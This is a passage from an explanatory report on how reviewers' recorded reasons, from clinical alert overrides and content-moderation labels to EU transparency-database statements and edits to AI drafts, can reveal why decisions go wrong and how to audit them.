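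Neither experiment shows that the answers were more truthful. Both measured whether a reason suited the alert, and removing unsuitable options improves that score even if nobody thinks harder. Someone who picks at random from ten options, four of them suitable, will give a suitable answer 40% of the time. If the hospital removes three of the unsuitable options, that rises to 57%. The shorter list may even make carelessness harder to detect, since an obviously absurd answer is one of the few signs of it.

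Checking whether a coded reason is true requires comparing it with something other than the code, as Slight and colleagues did with the test orders. Nobody appears to have made that comparison before and after a change to the menu of reasons.

It may be better to make the code carry out the action it describes. Wright and colleagues recommend letting doctors order the monitoring test, or stop the other drug, directly from the alert. Only one of their ten sites offered anything like this, and only for a few interactions. Some indirect evidence suggests that it works. The hospital system that Rehr and colleagues studied had previously used software that let doctors delete a mistaken allergy when they overrode the alert. Earlier research had found that doctors cancelled as many as 17% of the allergies that triggered alerts. Under the new software, which lacked this option, they corrected about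 2% of the allergies in the study, though the two figures come from different samples.

In the online shop, choosing "will check the backup first" would open the backup and hold the deletion until the reviewer has looked. A record of the action would then support the code.

Menus should probably also keep an option for giving no reason. If a hospital deleted "No Overridden Reason Selected", many of the doctors who now choose it would click another option without meaning it, and their answers would be mixed with those of colleagues who meant what they chose. The intensive care units allowed overrides without any explanation, which may be why "Inaccurate warning" remained rare enough to be useful. This is a guess, because no study here compares menus with and without a blank option.

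The latest research focuses more on reducing alerts than on improving the menus. Masud and colleagues propose that software check whether a patient has already taken a drug, instead of interrupting the doctor and relying on her to mention it. They estimate that this could remove 52% to 70% of the hospital's allergy alerts. The lower figure counts only patients who received the drug again after their allergy was recorded. The estimate assumes that these patients tolerated the drug, which the researchers have not yet confirmed. Some reactions may have come late or gone unrecorded.

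## Can moderation records explain a wrong decision?

Hospitals ask doctors to give a reason, but the reasons are often poor. Social media companies have mostly asked their reviewers only which rule a post breaks. A well-documented mistake from 2022 illustrates how much an investigator can learn from that answer.

In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page that the Taliban would reopen schools and colleges for girls and women in March, as the group's official spokesman had announced. A Facebook user began to report the post but never finished. The unfinished report triggered a classifier, which flagged the post as a possible breach of the rules on dangerous organisations and sent it to an Urdu-speaking reviewer. The reviewer removed it the same day for "praise" of a terrorist organisation. The page's administrator appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking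 reviewer upheld the removal. Both reviewers were wrong, because the rules allow people to report on such organisations.

The post then joined a queue for likely mistakes, which Facebook's owner, Meta, calls High-Impact False Positive Override. Nobody looked at it there. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue in mid-2022, and Meta's software had given other posts a higher priority. Meta restored the post on 25 February, after the Oversight Board selected the case. Meta created the Board to issue binding rulings on its moderation decisions.

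According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), Meta could not explain why two people had wrongly removed the post. Meta does not require moderators to document their reasons beyond classifying the content, in this case as praise. It could explain the queue's failure much better because it knew how the software had ranked the post and how many people were available to review it.

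### What "praise" leaves open

The label fits at least three explanations for the reviewer's decision. She may have misread the post, for example by thinking the newspaper endorsed the Taliban when it was only relaying an announcement. She may have understood the post but not known about the exception for reporting. Or she may have known about the exception and decided it didn't apply.

A company that wants to prevent the next mistake needs to know which of these happened:

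| What went wrong | What might help | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| She misread the post | More time, or showing her the linked article | Rewriting the exception |
| She did not know the exception | Training, or a reminder on the review screen | More time per post |
| She knew it and judged that it didn't apply | A clearer definition of "reporting" | Telling her that the exception exists |

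The last explanation is quite plausible here. Internal guidance told reviewers to remove content that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group, and a promise to reopen girls' schools arguably does that. Meta admitted that the guidance did not define "reporting on", and its policy was to remove a post if the user's intention was unclear. A conscientious reviewer could have removed the post by following these rules. In that case the guidance was at fault, and retraining her on it would make the same mistake more likely.

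The Oversight Board took agreement between two reviewers as a sign that moderators did not understand the rules well. The agreement is some evidence of this, because if each reviewer independently misjudged one such post in 20, both would misjudge the same post only once in 400. But a user whose post is restored on the first appeal has no reason to go to the Board, so the Board mostly sees posts on which two reviews went wrong, whatever the cause. The two reviewers may also have made different mistakes, which would produce the same record.

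### What Meta did about it

The Board asked Meta to assess how accurately reviewers apply the reporting exception, in order to find systemic causes of error. It had already asked for accuracy rates on the praise rule and for the share of removals that Meta reverses on appeal or second review, but Meta had given only partial answers.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, last updated in June 2023, lists the accuracy assessment as "assessing feasibility" and gives no results. Meta said it planned tools to collect more detail about exceptions. It was also exploring "decision tags", which reviewers could use to indicate that a post is allowed under an exception. All of this depended on a separate review of what "praise" should mean.

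If a reviewer leaves up a post about the Taliban, the record doesn't show whether she applied the exception or saw no praise in the post. Such tags would show which, so Meta could look for reviewers who never use the exception and check whether they know it. But a tag for posts that stay up would have recorded nothing about the newspaper's post, because both reviewers removed it.

To learn more about wrong removals, Meta would have to ask reviewers a question before they remove a post, such as "Is this post reporting on the organisation?" A reviewer who answers no and wrongly removes the post has either misread it or has a narrow idea of reporting. One who answers yes and still removes it either doesn't know about the exception for reporting or thinks it doesn't apply for another reason. The question would also remind reviewers of the exception, which would probably prevent some mistakes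 but would keep Meta from finding out how many reviewers had forgotten it.

An accuracy assessment has limits too. Experts who re-judge a sample of removed posts can estimate how often reviewers err, but they have only the same one-word label to explain why. Planted cases could reveal more about the reasons. Meta could show reviewers two versions of a news item, one of which explicitly states that the newspaper is reporting an announcement. Reviewers who remove only the other version probably know the exception but want a clearer sign of intent, while those who remove both may not know the exception at all.

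### The guidance that left no trace

A year earlier, the Board had dealt with a mistake whose cause was known. Facebook had wrongly removed an Instagram post about the isolation in prison of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). The company had misplaced internal guidance from 2017, so its reviewers had been working without it.

In its reply to the Board, Facebook (2021) said that reviewers answer a series of guiding questions that lead to a decision to remove the post or leave it up. The company also uses these answers to train classifiers that predict whether new posts break the rules. The lost guidance was part of a set of additional resources, with details and examples, that reviewers could consult, rather than one of the questions.

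The Board had asked Facebook to remove any errors caused by the missing guidance from its training data. Facebook declined, saying that no training data resulted directly from the guidance and that its absence had not affected the automated systems.

The second claim does not follow from the first. A reviewer without the guidance might well have answered that an acceptable post broke the rules, and Facebook says that reviewers' answers train the classifiers. Her mistake would then be in the training data with the same label as a correct removal. Facebook may have had other grounds for its confidence, but its reply doesn't give any.

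No question referred to the guidance, so nobody could search the records for decisions that it would have changed. Nobody could therefore calculate from the records how many posts reviewers wrongly removed while the guidance was missing, or how many of those mistakes became training examples. Someone would have had to review a sample of old posts again, using the guidance, to estimate either number.

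If a step of the reviewer's reasoning is described only in a manual, rather than put on the form as a question with a recorded answer, designers can't tell from the record whether she took that step.

### A public database of reasons

Meta and Facebook designed these records for their own use. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to outsiders. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must give the user a "statement of reasons". It must also submit a version without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database held 2.8 billion statements by 20 January 2024.

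Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, counted 33 fields about the content and the decision in the form that platforms had to use at the time. Ten of them took free text, and the other 23 offered fixed values. The main fields are:

- the ground for the decision, which is either that the content is illegal or that it violates the platform's own terms
- a category of violation from a fixed list, with optional keywords
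- the restriction, for example removing a post or suspending an account, and where it applies
- whether software detected the content (yes or no) and whether it made the decision (not, partially or fully)
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, in up to 5,000 characters of free text
- an explanation of why the content is illegal or violates the terms, in up to 2,000 characters

The database leaves out the post itself for privacy reasons. It also has no field for how to appeal, although the user's own copy must include this.

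In theory, this is a far better record than the word "praise", because the reviewer can write that a post quoted a Taliban spokesman and that they saw no sign that the newspaper was merely reporting.

### What platforms write in it

Kaushal and colleagues examined all 131 million statements that the largest platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. In the field for facts and circumstances, Google Shopping used one standard text in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok used a shorter one in 98.5%: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." These two texts account for about 69% of the sample. Facebook and Instagram each used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts.

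The shopping platform AliExpress was an exception. It told sellers, for instance, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product or that a product looked too much like another company's logo. So a platform can give specific reasons on the form even when it files hundreds of thousands of statements in ten days.

The stock texts may all be true, but they can't help anyone distinguish one decision from another. Platforms may keep better records internally, since the database holds only what companies choose to submit, though the Taliban case suggests that internal records can be just as uninformative.

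More recent statements don't look much better. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, took one statement from each of 25 platforms and checked whether any free text gave a reason why the item broke the rule. In 18 statements none did, or 24 under a stricter reading. The sample is small and almost all from a single day, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. Even so, individual entries show that a compulsory field guarantees only that something is entered, as with the hospital software that accepted a press of the space bar. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", which is French for "empty". Another explained that it did not know when the content had been posted and had copied the date of its decision so that the upload would work.

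### Broad categories

The fixed categories are easier to count than free text, but platforms often choose the vaguest ones. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Platforms had to choose one of 14 categories. For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn, the most common choice was "scope of platform service", which included nudity, age restrictions, language requirements and forbidden goods.

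The optional keywords could have made clear which of these a platform meant, but only four of the eight platforms used them. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not yet finished matching its own rules to the database's list.

The categories also overlapped. A platform that removed a sexual image could file it under pornography, under scope of service or, if it showed a child, under protection of minors. Trujillo and colleagues point out that if one platform reports mostly pornography and another mostly scope of service, nobody can tell from the database whether they removed very different material or the same kind.

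Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements cited the platform's own terms, instead of a law, as the ground for the decision. This widely cited figure is weaker evidence of vagueness than it may seem, because a statement can cite the terms and still name a specific category such as fraud.

### Did a person decide at all?

The fields about automation are the most important for studying human oversight. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements from the same eight platforms, found that the vast majority of decisions were automated. It is less clear how far to trust what each platform reports.

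Platforms also publish periodic transparency reports with totals, which Trujillo and colleagues compared with the database. X, formerly Twitter, marked no statements in the database as automated, but it reported that 74.3% of about two million actions against accounts were automated in a partly overlapping period. Facebook reported that it had removed about 47 million pieces of content automatically, or 94% of the total, but its statements never described a decision as fully automated. TikTok, by contrast, reported that 45% of its removals were automatic, compared with 95% in the database.

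Definitions may explain some of this. Meta has people check the accuracy of its systems, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that this is why it chose "partially automated". If so, the same value could describe both a post that a person reviewed before its removal and one that nobody saw until a later quality check. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone reviewed a post before it was removed needs to tell these cases apart.

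The problem persisted after the Commission standardised the reports in July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from the second half of that year. Facebook and Instagram still reported no fully automated decisions, and X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual even though it made them almost instantly. Whole groups of decisions also seem to be missing from the database. YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions taken on the platform's own initiative under its terms, not counting those against ads, but the database contained only 170,000.

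Such gaps are not stable, so researchers cannot simply correct for them. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the number of Instagram account terminations in Meta's transparency reports with the number Meta submitted to the database. The transparency report listed 5.4 million more terminations than the database in the third reporting period, but 5.3 million fewer in the fourth.

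Comparing two of a company's own publications can reveal that at least one is wrong or that they count different things, but it can't show that either is right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes checking statements against the original posts, which the DSA allows approved researchers to request in some circumstances. For example, two reviewers gave the newspaper's post the same label, so a consistency check would have found nothing wrong, but someone who read the post could have seen the mistake.

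In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) analyse 3.52 billion statements and place much of the blame on the database's design. They argue that choices about the form and data access prevent the database from meeting its aims before anyone runs an analysis.

### New categories in 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Commission also revised the database's categories to match those in the new transparency reports. There are now 17, including three catch-all categories. "Scope of platform service" and "pornography or sexualised content" are no longer categories. Nudity, adult sexual material, age restrictions and forbidden goods now appear as keywords under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

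Suppose a platform removes 1,000 pornographic pictures every month of 2025. It files them under pornography through June and under "other violation" from July. A chart of its statements would show pornography removals falling to zero in July and "other" violations rising by 1,000 a month, although its moderation had not changed. The keywords would let a researcher track these removals across both categories, but they are still optional.

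Merged categories cause a similar problem in Instagram's own reports, which Sekwenz and colleagues compared over time. The third report listed 32,877 removals for drugs and 11,571 for firearms, or 44,448 in total. The fourth had a single category for restricted goods and services, with 145,910 removals. Enforcement may have more than tripled, or the new category may include goods that Instagram previously counted under other categories.

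Outsiders can't repair the break in the database by re-sorting the old cases, because they don't have the posts. But if each platform filed a random sample of its decisions under both lists for a few months, researchers could estimate how much of each old category went into each new one. Any company that redesigns its approval menu could do the same, and it would be much easier at the time of the change than years later.

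The Commission's revision makes it easier to compare the database with the reports because they now share categories. Trujillo and colleagues could do much of this comparison by computer for the first time. However, the revision also makes it somewhat harder to compare records from before and after the change.

However, it did not remove the overlap. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) observe in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that any breach of a specific rule in a platform's terms is also a breach of its terms. A platform that removes a fraudulent advert can therefore truthfully choose either "scams" or "other violation", and the list includes no rule for choosing between them. Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort the written rules of 31 services into the categories, and it chose "other violation" for 21.4% of its labels, more than any other category. That result is weak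 evidence, since a human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels for specific passages, but the overlap is also visible in the published definitions.

### The case for short labels

Platforms have some good reasons for recording so little. Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer what a user intended, to reduce "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". A reviewer deciding whether the newspaper admired the Taliban might rely on its name or its politics, and another reviewer might guess differently.

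This is a good argument for limiting what reviewers judge, but a weaker one for limiting what they record. A reviewer could note, for example, that "the post does not say that it is reporting an announcement", and a colleague could check this against the text without guessing at anyone's motives.

The argument from speed is stronger. Meta says it has not asked reviewers to explain why a post is acceptable because this takes significant extra time and reduces the number of posts they can review. Suppose a review takes 30 seconds and giving a reason takes another 10. A reviewer could then handle 90 posts an hour instead of 120. Reviewers already fail to reach posts like the newspaper's, so more mistakes would go uncorrected.

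A company could learn why its reviewers go wrong by asking for a reason after only a random 1% of decisions. Under the same assumptions, this would add a tenth of a second to the average review. If the request appeared only after the reviewer had decided, she couldn't take extra care over the posts she would have to explain. Such a sample would probably not have included the newspaper's post, but it could have shown Meta whether reviewers who remove news about the Taliban tend to misread it, don't know the exception, or think it doesn't apply.

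## What do free-text reasons reveal that codes do not?

A menu offers only the reasons its designer thought of. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it could say that they would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart, or pick "Other". They also typed 98 comments, many of which gave reasons that had no code. Some doctors wrote that the matter was another physician's responsibility, others that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that the advice was wrong.

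Typed reasons can also reveal that the software is broken. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, discovered this by chance while reading the comments doctors and nurses typed when they overrode alerts. Some comments were furious, and when colleagues looked into a few of those alerts, they found real faults.

### Angry comments and broken alerts

In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked the network's alerts systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules triggered at least one alert each, and 120 of these drew ten or more comments, 36,369 in total. A researcher read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once when its stated conditions were not met, and as improvable if it did not account for something important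 in the patient's record.

Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken and 13 were improvable. These 75 faulty rules made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use, and the true share may be higher because nobody checked the rules with few comments.

One broken rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was supposed to appear if the patient's potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it in the last 90 days. Users objected that there had been a test, and one wrote "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The alert was being triggered by text in a field meant for numbers. When a laboratory couldn't use a blood sample, it might enter "hemolyzed", meaning that the blood cells had burst. After the hospital changed the rule to require a number below 3.0, the alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Some of the alerts this removed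 may have been valid, because the new rule also seems to have stopped warning about patients with no recent test.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. One user responded "He is on beta blocker!", another wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", and a third wrote "you are stupid". The rule checked for drugs in the class "beta blocker", but the hospital's drug list filed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blocker" because it acts on two kinds of receptor. The alert therefore appeared for patients who were already on the recommended treatment. By the time of the study, the team that maintained the alerts had corrected this one and made several other changes, so nobody could measure the effect of the correction.

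The same mistake later appeared in an alert for anaesthetists, and this time one comment was enough to find it. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that warned when a patient had not received a beta blocker in the 24 hours before heart bypass surgery. A user commented that the patient had "already received beta blocker", and the record showed two doses of carvedilol. After the hospital added carvedilol to the alert's list of beta blockers, the alert fired 97% less often.

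The most useful of these comments state a fact about the patient that someone else can look up. From a code such as "Inaccurate warning", the hospital would have learned that something was wrong with the digoxin alert, but from "K is 4.3" it could tell that the potassium value was the thing to check. In the online shop, a developer could similarly use the typed reason "90 days back is 6 Sept, not 1 Sept" to test whether the agent miscounts days.

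### What the number of comments misses

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of deciding which rules to examine first. The simplest ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment. The second ranked rules by the share of their comments that contained anything from a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggest irritation.

The third used a naïve Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns from labelled examples. A researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not. The program then counted how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the two groups, and combined these frequencies to assign each new comment to the more likely group. It is called "naïve" because it treats each word as occurring independently of the others. The ranking was based on the share of each rule's comments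 that the program classified as worth investigating.

| Ranking | AUC | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 0.487 | 8 |
| Irritated words | 0.723 | 16 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

AUC ("area under the curve") is here the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The 75 faulty and 45 sound rules form 3,375 such pairs, and the list of irritated words put about 2,440 of them in the right order. The ranking by number of comments did no better than chance overall and worse than chance at the top, where a random top 20 would contain 12 or 13 faulty rules.

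Rubins and colleagues note that clinicians typically use the comment field to add clinical context, for example that the patient is going home today. A sound alert can therefore collect many comments like this.

The word list may perform worse in another hospital, because the researchers built it from the same comments they tested it on. They also judged which rules were faulty by following up comments, so they could identify only the rules that a reader of comments would find faulty. Still, the network could use the idea with little effort. The comments averaged 25 characters, and the team decided to read all of them every day, with those that expressed irritation highlighted, instead of maintaining the classifier.

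Comments can also expose a rule that has been broken since its first day. Hospitals often watch for sudden changes in how often an alert fires, but a rule that has always been wrong may fire at a steady rate. Sudden faults are easier to detect this way. Rubins and colleagues describe an alert that someone altered to fire for every adult, in order to take a screenshot, and then released by mistake. It appeared in 2,042 patient encounters within four hours, compared with an average of 1.5 a day after the repair. Any chart of alert counts would have shown the jump, although complaints from users reached the team first.

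A more recent procedure from the Mayo Clinic uses override counts first and people's explanations second. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, ranked about 1,500 alerts by how often staff overrode them in the first half of 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these were steady throughout the period, so counting overrides can find a long-standing problem if the alert fires often enough. A panel of more than 30 experts then discussed why staff overrode them. The most overridden alert, with almost 300,000 overrides, prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicines, but it also appeared when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

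In April 2023, overrides jumped for an infection control alert that the panel did not recognise. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews with its users revealed several causes, including that the hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The researchers note that dashboards can't explain why such a trend occurs.

The Mayo procedure is a sensible way to reduce interruptions because it starts with the alerts that interrupt most often. A faulty rule that fires ten times a week would never reach the panel, but a single comment about carvedilol could expose it. No one has compared the two approaches on the same alerts. Aaron and colleagues ranked rules by the frequency of comments, not overrides, so their poor result doesn't show that counting overrides fails.

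### Empty fields and passwords

Most reviewers leave the free-text field blank. Rubins and colleagues counted 623,270 override comments at two large hospital systems between January 2019 and June 2022, but users left them on only 1.8% of alerts at one and 0.9% at the other. In Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues found that most of the few typed entries were meaningless. An alert without comments may therefore be sound, or its users may have stopped bothering to write them.

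Both hospital systems also let users click on a smiling, neutral or frowning face and then add a comment. At the Boston system, about two thirds of the 6,028 clicks had no comment. The teams did not investigate those clicks, because they couldn't tell from a frown alone whether the user disliked the alert, its timing or the whole computer system.

People also misjudge who will read what they write. Some typed "implant is MRI compatible" into an alert about a scan, apparently believing the scanning staff would see it, but the software did not pass it on. Others typed their passwords, perhaps because they mistook the comment box for a second signature field. The hospitals had to add a filter that removes likely passwords before the comments go to the team that reads them.

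This is why Wright and colleagues left typed reasons out of their ten-site study. A coding agent's logs would be just as hard to share with outside auditors if developers pasted access keys or customer data into a comment. An organisation can keep the original text and give auditors only categories derived from it, but then the auditors have to trust whoever assigned them.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

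A sincere explanation may have little to do with how a person decided. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. They explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

Psychologists have since studied "choice blindness", a failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and then asked people why they had chosen the face they had turned down. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had never made. In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, participants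 noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

Wu tried this with people who label AI outputs. Fifty online participants each chose the better AI response in 20 pairs. After four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

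One pair of responses addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited its claim about the object's brightness.

These justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so an auditor could not have picked them out by length or timing. But some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so, since Wu counted it as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response was the wrong one. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and some justifications matched the original choice rather than the text on the screen. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text with nothing at stake, and could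 no longer see both responses. An employee who had just refused to let an agent delete customer data would probably notice if her decision appeared on the screen as an approval.

The 91% figure should therefore not be applied to professional reviewers. The experiments do show that people can write a fluent reason for a decision even when that reason did not lead to it. An auditor can rely more on a comment such as "K is 4.3", because it is true or false regardless of what the doctor was thinking.

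### Asking for a reason changes the decision

Having to write a reason can lead people to decide differently. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomised 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to combinations of three interventions. One intervention required doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection to type a justification, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a smaller pilot trial of the same idea, in which the message "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" appeared if the doctor left the box empty, but nothing appeared if the doctor cancelled the prescription.

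In the main trial, the rate of prescribing antibiotics for conditions that don't call for them fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with the justification prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the prompt's own effect was about seven percentage points. The much smaller pilot found no significant effect on clearly inappropriate prescriptions. According to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017), inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices in the year after the interventions ended, so doctors had not learned a lasting habit.

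This is good for patients, but it means that the stored reasons come only from doctors who went ahead with the prescription. Those who changed their minds at the prompt wrote nothing. The file will contain few of the weakest reasons, because some of the doctors who had them decided not to prescribe.

The direction of the effect depends on which choice requires a reason. In the trial, doctors had to justify going against the on-screen advice, and they went against it less often. If an AI agent's reviewer has to type a reason only when she rejects a command, she may well reject fewer commands, including some she should have stopped. Asking for reasons for a random sample of all decisions, as Meta could, would not bias her towards approving.

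In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) later studied what clinicians write when colleagues can see it. They collected 560 justifications from 50 clinicians in Chicago, concerning opioids, risky drug combinations in older people and unnecessary tests rather than antibiotics. Clinicians wrote something in 64% of cases, far more often than in ordinary override fields, perhaps partly because of the visible notice about a missing justification.

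The justifications averaged only 29 characters. Three physicians rated whether each one described an appropriate decision, without seeing the rest of the record:

| Rating | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Appropriate | 29% |
| Inappropriate | 6% |
| Uncertain | 65% |

"Kidney stone" was rated an uncertain reason for prescribing an opioid, while "inoperable chronic pancreatitis" was rated appropriate. Many clinicians wrote some version of "benefits outweigh risk", a reason any prescriber could give for any drug.

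The physicians were uncertain about 76% of the justifications for opioids, but only two of the 38 for unnecessary tests. This is probably because a single fact often settles whether a test is justified. For example, "Suprapubic tenderness and urgency" is a good reason for a urine test, but "history of utis" (urinary tract infections) is not. Whether an opioid is justified depends on the dose, the alternatives and the patient's history, and few people will explain all of that in 29 characters. Short reasons are most useful to an auditor when the rule has clear exceptions and the reviewer only has to name the one that applies.

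### Turning text into data

To count typed reasons, someone has to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. Traditionally, two people sort every comment separately and then discuss their disagreements, as Brown and colleagues did. This works for 560 comments but would take a great deal of work for 600,000. Searching for a list of words takes much less work, but it misses misspellings and unexpected phrasing.

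Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, compared several methods on the reasons that doctors in Oxfordshire had typed when prescribing antibiotics. In the Oxford hospitals alone, the reasons came in 86,611 different wordings, including "infction" and "sepsis?source". The task was to identify the type of infection from 11 categories. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the labels it assigned that were right) and recall R (the share of the true labels it found):

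F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect method scores 1.

| Method | F1, Oxford hospitals | F1, Banbury hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 after further training | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Medical BERT model after further training | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The last two were trained on 4,000 wordings that researchers had labelled by hand. BERT is a small, older language model that ran on a single graphics card, so a hospital could sort its comments without sending them to another company. GPT-4 was already old when the study came out, and current models would probably do better from instructions alone.

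The typed reasons named a specific source of infection 31% more often than the standard diagnosis codes for the same hospital stays. They also recorded doubt, as in "? UTI".

Accuracy depends on small details of the set-up. Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, used GPT-5 to sort comments from a Stanford hospital, where an AI system warned staff that a patient might be getting worse. Of 778 comments, 153 held no useful information. For the rest, the researchers measured agreement between the model and a human coder by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

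κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model agreed with the human on 82% of comments about why a patient was getting worse (κ = 0.76) and on 83% of comments about what staff did next (κ = 0.78). In a test on 40 comments about what staff did next, telling the model what role to play and where the comments came from raised κ from 0.42 to 0.73. Pasting comments into the chat gave a κ of about 0.6 to 0.7, but uploading them as a spreadsheet gave only 0.2 to 0.4. The final agreement figures may be slightly too high, because the human and the model had already discussed their disagreements on a fifth of the comments and both had adjusted.

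High agreement can hide poor performance on rare reasons. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (2026), language models agreed with an expert panel on 93.5% of coding decisions and human analysts on 92.7%, but kappa averaged only 0.34 for both. Most codes applied to few texts. If a complaint occurs in 5% of comments, a coder who never marks it will be right 95% of the time and have a kappa of zero. A hospital looking for faults needs the rare comments, such as the one about carvedilol.

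Models also do better with plain facts than with interpretation. *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments* (2026) found that GPT-4o and a human agreed 98% of the time on whether a comment described the writer's personal experience, but only 67% of the time on whether it reported a definite outcome. GPT-4o is an old model too, but people also find interpretation harder. A model could probably tell whether a moderator's note mentions the exception for news reporting, but would have more trouble telling whether the moderator understood it.

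Models that extract reasons from free text occasionally invent one. In *Understanding contraceptive switching rationales from real world clinical notes* (2025), GPT-4 extracted patients' reasons for changing contraceptives with 91.4% accuracy and made up 2.2% of them. In an oversight record, an invented reason would be attributed to a named reviewer who never gave it, so the record has to keep the original text beside the model's label.

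Keeping the text also lets an organisation apply new categories to old decisions. When the European Commission revised its list of moderation categories in 2025, nobody outside the platforms could re-sort the earlier decisions. A hospital that has kept its doctors' comments can sort ten years of them under a new list, if the comments are detailed enough.

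## What does an edit say about the reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who corrects an AI's draft leaves evidence of her judgement without answering any extra questions. If the software saves both the draft and the version she released, the pair is an edit record from which anyone can later compute her changes. Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients can accumulate many of these records. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes 146,681 sets of a patient's message, the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply, extracted from three months of Stanford's records.

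Together, the AI's draft and the final message also show where an error came from. If a patient receives the wrong dose, an auditor can't tell from the final message alone whether the AI wrote that dose and the doctor missed it, or the doctor typed it herself.

### Measuring the difference

The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A computer works it out from the beginnings of the two texts. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the draft and the first j characters of the final version, then

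d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they don't. The three terms stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The calculation starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, because turning a text into nothing means deleting all of it.

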